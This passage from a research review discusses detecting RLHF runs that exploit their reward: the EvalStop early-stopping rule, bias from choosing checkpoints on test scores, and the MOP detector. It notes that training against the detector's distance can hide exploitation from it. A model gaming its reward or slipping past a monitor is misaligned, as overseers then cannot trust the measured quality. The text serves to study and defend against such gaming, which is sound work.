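The simplest sign of trouble is a falling score on a test that played no part in training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign to decide when to stop training on platforms where many customers share hardware. The platform regularly evaluates each run on a downstream measure, such as a benchmark or a win rate. If an RLHF run's score falls from one evaluation to the next twice in a row, the platform stops the run, saves its best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

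For example, if the scores are 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.56, the run stops after the fifth evaluation and the platform keeps the third checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation. Each workload had 200 training jobs, of which about 80% used RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the downstream score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it rose until the end of training, with some noise. The platform evaluated RLHF jobs after every 15% of training.

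| Stopping rule | Share of stopped jobs that were exploiting the reward (precision) | Share of exploiting jobs that the rule stopped (recall) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

EvalStop also cut the average time to finish a job by 9.4% compared with the same scheduling method without early stopping. The savings are modest because the rule can stop a job only after the peak and two more evaluations. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

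The false-positive rate seems to include healthy non-RLHF jobs, which could hardly have triggered the rule. The first rule in the table stops every RLHF job, so its rate among healthy RLHF jobs must be 100%. The listed 64.5% makes sense only if the count includes other healthy jobs. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's rate would be a little over 2%.

Precision and recall fell as the scores became noisier. When the standard deviation of each score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. At 0.12, they fell to 81.1% and 69.6%.

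A more important limitation is that true quality keeps rising in the simulator's healthy runs, which makes two declines in a row rare, while real runs often level off. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling in descending order, and the chance of at least one double decline over six evaluations is 52%. A double decline on a plateau would therefore be poor evidence of exploitation. Stopping does little harm if the plateau is permanent, but if it is temporary, the run would lose its later gains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main missing test is to apply the rule to records of real training runs.

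### How the choice of checkpoint changes a comparison

Checkpoint selection also affects which training method appears best. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares four ways to decide where a partly written answer should branch into alternative endings during reinforcement learning. Two are existing methods used as baselines, and two are new methods that branch where the model's belief about the final answer changes most. The researchers trained three models with each method, separately on mathematics and programming, for 24 runs in total. A program checked the answers, so the rewards had little systematic error.

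They tested each run every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest average across the benchmarks. Because the published results come from the same benchmarks, they contain selection bias. To measure its effect, they recalculated all the results under two other rules for choosing the checkpoint.

| Rule | Checkpoint reported | Average gain over the fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The same training step for every method in a comparison | – |
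| Single best (the published rule) | The one with the highest average score | About 1.3 points |
| Best per benchmark | A different one for each benchmark if necessary | 1.98 points for the baselines, 1.71 for the new methods |

The researchers list the gains in the last row and report that picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark scores 0.52 points higher on average than the published rule. The 1.3 follows from these figures because half the runs used baselines.

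They conclude that selecting peaks favours the baselines and therefore can't explain the new methods' lead. The evidence supports this for the per-benchmark rule, where the baselines gained 0.27 points more than the new methods. They don't report the gain from the published rule separately for each group, so that rule could have favoured either.

One of the new methods led in mathematics on all three models under every rule, but some smaller differences disappeared or reversed at the fixed budget. On OLMo-3-7B, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 in mathematics under the published rule, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed budget. In programming on Qwen3-4B, a new method led by 32.2 to 31.8 under the published rule, but a baseline led at the fixed budget. A gain of 1.3 points from checkpoint selection is larger than many of the differences between methods, so a comparison could easily be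 wrong if only one method's peak score was reported.

Peak selection can change which method wins even without noise. Suppose method A reaches 40% and stays there, while method B reaches 43% halfway through and ends at 37%. B wins if each method is judged at its peak, but A wins at the fixed budget. B's peak may be real, but a developer would benefit only by finding it without looking at the test results. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) avoids selecting on test results by choosing every method's checkpoint on separate validation tasks and using the benchmarks only for reporting. It also analyses the full training curves to show which methods deteriorate, and notes that choosing by peak can favour a baseline that gets worse later.

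A simpler safeguard is fixed-budget reporting, in which researchers choose the number of training steps in advance and report every method at that point, so no method gains from having its luckiest checkpoint selected. This can penalise a method that learns quickly and then declines, and it can introduce bias if researchers set the budget after seeing the training curves. Reporting both the fixed-budget result and the result at a peak checkpoint chosen on separate data would show how much of a method's advantage depends on knowing when to stop training.

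When there is too little data for a separate held-out set, researchers can split the data they have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) randomly divided 100 prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing the best of eight checkpoints on one half and scoring it on the other. In six of seven settings, the checkpoint chosen most often was the one the paper reported.

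### What each method knows beyond the reward

The three proposals differ most in the information they add to the training reward.

| Method | Added information | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-guided selection | None during training, though tuning $p$ used 500 problems with known answers | Any flaw in the reward |
| MOP | A sample of SFT answers and a specially trained reward model | Flaws that the SFT model already had |
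| EvalStop | Downstream scores throughout training | Flaws that the downstream test also misses |

A developer using a learned reward needs MOP, a downstream score, or both. MOP takes little compute and requires no correct answers, so it could be used to flag when a human comparison is needed. A downstream score measures quality more directly, but only for the tasks it covers. When the reward comes from a program that checks answers, the main problem is noise, and more test questions may help more than a more sophisticated selection rule. Chang and colleagues found that using 1,024 questions instead of 32 to choose SFT checkpoints raised accuracy on commonsense tasks by 0.87 points. Even with 1,024 questions, the gain over the last checkpoint was only 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

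### Whether the stopping score becomes a new proxy

Once a downstream score is used to decide when to stop training, it is no longer an independent measure of the result. The platform keeps the checkpoint with the highest score, so the score becomes a proxy too, and that highest score tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality.

Selection pressure is weak within a single run. Suppose a test has 500 questions, so that a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If six checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.8 points better than it is. If the developer launches 20 such runs with different settings and keeps the best of all 120 checkpoints, the overestimate rises to nearly 6 points. Correlation between checkpoints reduces both figures. A developer who also uses the results to design the next runs can overfit to the test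 questions, which is the problem of a reused holdout. New questions of the same kind would reveal these errors, but not a systematic error such as a judge's preference for long answers.

The pressure is stronger when developers train on the measure itself, as Miao and colleagues do with their detector. In some runs they subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, which trains the model to avoid unusual answers. MOP then stays low, but this is weak evidence that exploitation has stopped, because training has directly reduced the distance MOP depends on. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting models, which is better evidence because it played no part in the training. On Anthropic-Harmless prompts, for instance, Llama 2 7B trained with this penalty won 39% of comparisons with the version trained without it and lost 16%. A developer who stops runs by a downstream score needs a similar outside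 check, such as human comparisons that don't influence when any run stops.
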